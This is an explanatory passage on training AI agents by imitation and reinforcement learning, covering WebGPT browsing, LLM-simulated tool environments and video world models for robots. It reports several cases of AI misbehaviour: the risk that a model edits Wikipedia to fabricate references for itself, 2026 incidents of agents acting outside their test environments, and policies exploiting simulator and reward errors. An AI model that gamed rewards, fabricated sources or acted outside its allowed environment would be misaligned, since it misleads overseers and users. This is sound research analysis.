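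The same fault is much easier to detect when the policy walks the path itself and training compares its runs with the expert's. The policy then spends about a fifth of its time at the bottom of the cliff, so its average error is 0.2. To reduce that error to 0.01, it has to fall in only about one run in a hundred, and its expected cost is then 0.2.

The thesis gives the same figures as the earlier bounds on compounding errors, but shows that they do not depend on the details of behavioural cloning. In the worst case, the error of any method that only checks the policy's actions in the expert's states grows with T². Methods that compare whole runs can keep the error proportional to T, but they need an accurate simulator or the real world.

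Foster, Block and Misra's more favourable results for cloning assume that the network can represent the expert. Swamy replies that his own work mainly concerns networks that cannot. He also cites Li and Zhang, who later found that interaction has an advantage in Foster and colleagues' setting if one counts the expert's individual labelled actions instead of whole demonstrations.

Even with practice through DAgger, error may still grow quadratically when mistakes cannot be undone. Finding good behaviour through practice can also take too many attempts. With two possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a million different runs. Starting some runs from states in the expert's record can greatly reduce the search.

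The experiments on summaries therefore leave out one of the main reasons for letting a robot act. They measure what a language model gains from its own answers when the rules are known, and give little evidence of how much a robot would learn from seeing a door fail to open. For the same reason, the finding that a fixed record of the policy's own answers can replace some fresh samples may not apply to robots, whose later behaviour can lead to states missing from the record.

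An environment may matter more for tasks with a generation-verification gap, where success is easier to recognise than to achieve. A reward model that recognises the exit of a maze is easy to learn, but it doesn't encode where the walls are. Training a policy to reach the exit also requires the maze, a simulator of it, or recorded data that covers the useful routes.

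## Tools, the web and learned simulators as training environments

Developers can always compute the text that results when a language model adds a token, but they cannot always compute how another program will respond when that text is a command. For example, if the model writes a command to move a meeting, the calendar program either moves the meeting or returns an error. To train a policy on such tasks, developers have to connect it to the real program or to something else that can produce the replies.

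### Browsing the live web

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) trained versions of GPT-3 to answer questions using a text-based web browser. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a collection drawn from Reddit. At each step the model read a short description of its situation, including the question and the visible part of the current page. It then wrote a command, such as searching Bing, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser carried out the command and produced a new description, which was the model's only record of its earlier steps. After browsing, the model wrote an answer from the question and the passages it had quoted.

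Training had to begin with imitation, because GPT-3 had not learned the format of the commands. People recorded about 6,000 demonstrations with a graphical version of the same browser. Annotators then made about 21,500 comparisons of pairs of answers, and the final reward models were trained on about 16,000 of them. Each answer came with its quotations, so annotators could check whether the sources supported it without researching the question themselves. Nakano and colleagues warn that this method also rewards a model for choosing quotations that look convincing, even if they give an unfair picture of the evidence.

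The reward model scored only the finished answer and its references, and PPO combined this score with the usual KL penalty. A browsing run could take up to 100 actions to produce one score, so the researchers had the model write 15 more answers from the same quotations after every run. This amounts to resetting to the moment browsing ended, which is possible because the rest of the task is ordinary text. The extra answers roughly halved the number of runs needed.

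These are the main results for the largest model, with 175 billion parameters:

| Answers from | Compared with | Preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | The cloned policy | 58% |
| Best of 64 from the cloned policy | The cloned policy | 68% |
| Best of 64 from the cloned policy | The human demonstrators | 56% |
| Best of 64 from the cloned policy | The highest-voted Reddit answers | 69% |

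Combining reinforcement learning with best-of-64 selection gave little benefit over selection alone. Reinforcement learning at first seemed much better than cloning, but tuning the number of passes through the demonstrations and the sampling randomness closed much of the gap.

Nakano and colleagues suggest several reasons why best-of-n selection did better than reinforcement learning with the same reward model. Selection uses far more computing for each question and needs no tuning. The reward model was also trained mainly on answers from cloned policies and best-of-n selection, so its scores may have been more reliable for answers of those kinds.

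Another of their reasons is specific to tools. A model has to choose a link before it knows what the page contains, but selection happens after the model has read many pages and answered from them. Suppose that only one link in ten leads to a good source and nothing on the results page shows which one. A single attempt that follows one link finds a good source 10 per cent of the time, however well the policy is trained, while 64 independent attempts find at least one 99.9 per cent of the time. This works because visiting an unhelpful web page does no harm.

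The 56 per cent preference over the demonstrators suggests that feedback improved the system beyond what it had learned by imitation. However, as the researchers acknowledge, a policy can also beat its demonstrators by imitating them with fewer random mistakes.

### The cost of live access

A policy that trains on a live service can affect things outside its developers' control. WebGPT could only send queries to Bing and follow existing links, and Nakano and colleagues judged the risk very low. But they pointed out that a model able to fill in web forms could edit Wikipedia to create a reference for its own answer. If the model ever tried this, even without a demonstration, reinforcement learning would probably make it more common, because the reward model would be given only an answer with a good reference. They argued that developers should need stronger evidence of safety before giving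 more capable models web access, even during training.

Such risks interrupted training at large laboratories in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Both pauses followed incidents in which the companies' agents acted outside their test environments.

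Live services are also slow, charge for use and change without warning, so many developers look for a substitute. Premise 3, the requirement for the real environment or a faithful simulator, therefore matters in practice.

### A language model in place of office software

Simia, the method in *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2025), replaces the software with o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. The simulator's prompt describes the available tools and the format of their replies, and includes one recorded example and the current run so far. When the policy issues a command, o4-mini writes the result or an error message.

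In one example, an airline assistant requests a customer's details. The simulator has no customer database, so it infers the customer's reservation from the conversation and generates a matching address, date of birth and payment card. At the end of the run, o4-mini also judges whether the policy completed the task and gives a reward of 1 or 0, without any human judgement of the behaviour.

The project also simulated users, but only to produce examples for imitation. GPT-5 and o4-mini wrote complete conversations in one go, including the user's requests, the assistant's commands and the tools' replies. In the reinforcement learning stage, o4-mini simulated only the tools and the reward.

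That stage used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a relative of PPO that needs no value network. The policy attempts the same task several times, and the advantage of each attempt is

A = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

In GRPO, if two of eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of 1.73 and each failure −0.58. Training then makes the actions in the successful attempts more likely. The method depends on returning to the same starting point many times, which is easy in a simulator but often impossible with a live service.

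Li and colleagues compared training in a simulated environment with training in the real one on OfficeBench, a set of tasks involving documents, spreadsheets, calendars and email. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on tasks that need one application and tested it on tasks that need two or three.

| Training | Two applications | Three applications |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 10.9% |
| Imitation of simulated runs | 57.8% | 27.3% |
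| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in the real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning in the simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

The simulator did slightly better than the software it replaced, which Li and colleagues attribute to its error messages. The real environment returned short, fixed messages when a command failed, while o4-mini generated messages that explained the problem, for example that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break. Because the simulator differed from the real environment in this way, the policy could correct its mistake and earn the reward.

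The result is weak evidence that simulated training is better than real training, but stronger evidence that it can match real training on these tasks. Judging by the percentages, each test had only about 50 tasks, so the differences may amount to two or three tasks. The simulator also supplied the reward, so its messages may not explain the whole difference.

Most of the improvement came from imitation before reinforcement learning began. For that stage, the researchers expanded 76 recorded runs into 30,000 simulated ones. Training on simulated runs gave similar results on OfficeBench to training on the same number of real ones. Much of the simulator's value was therefore that it could produce more examples.

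### Does consistency matter more than fidelity?

*Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated* (Tang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) simulates even more of the environment with a much smaller model. Its method, TRUSTEE, uses the open model Qwen3-8B to write the tasks, play the user, produce the tools' replies and judge the result. The simulator needs only the tools' names and descriptions, so the tools don't have to work. As the policy's average reward rises, the program makes the tasks harder by adding tools, giving the simulated user less expertise or applying stricter standards.

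Tang and colleagues argue that "reasonable and consistent interaction feedback is enough", so a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the real world. In their example, a simulated weather service reports light rain in Seattle. It matters little whether it was actually raining, because the policy can still learn to choose the weather tool, give it the right city and date, read the reply and answer accordingly. They cite an earlier project, ZeroSearch, in which a 7-billion-parameter language model replaced a search engine during training and gave comparable results.

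Their own experiments show that training with such a simulator can work. The clearest gain was for a base model with no training in following instructions, whose score on one set of single-turn tool calls rose from 4.7 to 72.5 per cent. Much of this gain probably came from learning to write valid calls, which hardly depends on the content of the simulator's replies.

The gains were smaller for Qwen3-8B, which could already use tools and was trained in an environment simulated by another copy of the same model. The researchers also tested the version of Qwen3-8B that Li and colleagues had trained and released. The table gives the percentage of tasks each model completed in a test of multi-turn tool calls and in three customer-service settings.

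| Test | Original Qwen3-8B | TRUSTEE | Simia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls over several turns | 39.9 | 46.4 | 2.0 |
| Airline | 24.0 | 26.0 | 38.0 |
| Retail | 43.0 | 45.6 | 35.1 |
| Telecom | 15.8 | 17.5 | 3.5 |

TRUSTEE's customer-service gains are well within the margin of error, and the confidence intervals overlap slightly even for its larger gain in the first row. Simia's model, which had trained for airline and retail tasks, improved on the airline test but did much worse on the unfamiliar ones. Differences in how models are expected to write tool calls may explain part of that drop. The retail result also conflicts with Li and colleagues' own test, in which the same model scored 52.9 per cent and the original model 31.6. The two teams clearly tested the model differently, so the measured success of a simulated training run can depend on who runs the test.

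None of this directly tests the claim about consistency. A direct test would compare accurate replies with invented but consistent ones. The closest experiment replaced the 8-billion-parameter simulator with one of 397 billion. Performance improved in only two of nine comparisons, and Qwen3-8B scored 41.3 per cent on tool calls over several turns with the larger simulator, compared with 46.4 per cent with the smaller one. Tang and colleagues suggest that compressing the larger model may have weakened it. A more capable model is also not necessarily a more faithful simulator, as the studies of simulated customers showed.

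The weather example works because the policy only needs to learn a procedure that is the same whatever the reply contains. An airline's system, however, might refuse changes to its cheapest tickets. A simulator that always allows them is consistent, but it teaches the policy to promise customers changes that the real system will reject. Consistency is enough for learning how to use a reply, but anything the policy has to learn about the tool itself must also be true of the real tool. Detailed error messages therefore help only if they describe rules that the real program follows.

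The simulated judge, Qwen3-8B, adds its own errors. In a test on 410 runs that a program had also marked, it accepted 93 per cent of the runs that the program marked as correct, but 28 per cent of the runs it accepted were wrong according to the program. The program was unreliable too. When people checked 20 of the runs that the program had rejected, they found that half were correct.

### Training a robot inside a video model

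A robot's simulator has to predict what the cameras will show after each movement. Engineers usually program the physics, but they can also train a model on recordings, and researchers call the result a world model. For *PrimeSim*, Davies, Ma and colleagues (2026) took a model that generates ordinary video and trained it further on 30,110 hours of recordings from 22 kinds of robot. About a sixth of those hours came from other simulators. Given the current images and a series of movements, PrimeSim generates the next images from three cameras, at about ten time steps a second.

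PrimeSim generates each stretch of video from its own earlier output, so its errors compound as a cloned driver's do. The remedy resembles DAgger, because the researchers continued training the model on images it had generated. In tests of one to two minutes, training on whole episodes of its own output more than halved the drop in image accuracy from start to finish.

Davies and colleagues then used PrimeSim to test and train policies for a robot arm. The policies had learned by imitating demonstrations of ten tasks in LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator that served as the reference. They ran eight policies of differing ability from the same 300 starting positions in both simulators. The policies ranked in the same order in both, and PrimeSim's estimates of their success rates differed from LIBERO's by 2.8 percentage points on average. Another video model, fine-tuned on recordings of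 the same tasks, was off by 8.3 points on average and underestimated the best policy's success rate by 18.3 points.

The training experiment trained one imitation policy with GRPO for 200 steps entirely inside PrimeSim and used LIBERO only to measure the result.

| Where the policy was tested | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| LIBERO | 61.7% | 73.2% |
| PrimeSim | 60.1% | 71.9% |

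PrimeSim's estimates stayed within 1.6 points of LIBERO's, and practice in a world learned from recordings improved the policy in a simulator it had not trained in. This counts against a strict reading of premise 3, because a developer with enough recordings can train a substitute for the environment and let the policy act there.

The experiment leaves out human judgement of the behaviour and tests on a physical robot, both important parts of the problem. A program trained to recognise completed tasks in the images supplied the reward. LIBERO, like PrimeSim, is a simulator, and Davies and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that training in PrimeSim improves a physical robot.

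### Exploiting a simulator's errors

A simulator that is accurate for the current policy can become misleading as that policy trains. Suppose a robot has to pick up a cup. A careful grasp succeeds 60 per cent of the time in both the simulator and reality. A quick swipe succeeds 5 per cent of the time in reality, but the simulator shows the cup in the gripper after 80 per cent of swipes.

| How often the policy swipes | Simulated success | Real success |
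|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60.2% | 59.5% |
| 50% | 70.0% | 32.5% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 5.0% |

At first the simulator's estimate is wrong by less than one point, so testing the untrained policy would not alert developers to the problem. Training then makes the swipe more common, because it favours whatever earns the most reward in the simulator. Over-optimisation of a reward model happens the same way, but here the error is in the predicted consequences. Even a perfect judge would not catch it, because the simulated video shows the cup in the gripper.

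In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Schmidhuber trained a policy inside a learned model of a game in which the player dodges fireballs, and the policy exploited the model's errors. In some runs it moved in a way that stopped the simulated monsters from firing. With the least random version of the model, policies survived for about 2,090 time steps in the simulation but only about 190 in the real game, no better than moving at random. Making the model's predictions more random made its errors harder to exploit. With a suitable amount of randomness, policies survived for about 920 steps in the simulation and about 1,090 in the real game. The assistant that Suh and colleagues trained with a role-playing user is a milder case, because it had adapted to a user who was unusually easy to help.

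PrimeSim makes the kind of errors that a policy could exploit. WorldSimProbe, a test of world models, checks for cases in which the robot fails to make a commanded movement but objects respond as though it had. PrimeSim scored 85.7 for avoiding contact that the robot's motion did not justify, but only 37.1 for whether pushing, pulling, dropping and similar actions had the right effects. Both scores were the highest among the six models tested.

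The reward in PrimeSim is another weak point, because a run counts as successful if the classifier labels even one frame a success. If the classifier mislabelled one frame in a thousand, with independent errors, 18 per cent of failed runs with 200 frames would earn the reward.

Davies and colleagues' results show no sign that the policy exploited such errors. Its success rate rose by 11.8 points in PrimeSim and 11.5 in LIBERO, whereas exploitation would have produced a much larger rise in PrimeSim. However, the team deliberately kept the training short. The accuracy test could not show how accurate the simulator remains for a policy that has spent a long time optimising against it, because the eight policies in that test had learned from demonstrations and had never trained in PrimeSim.
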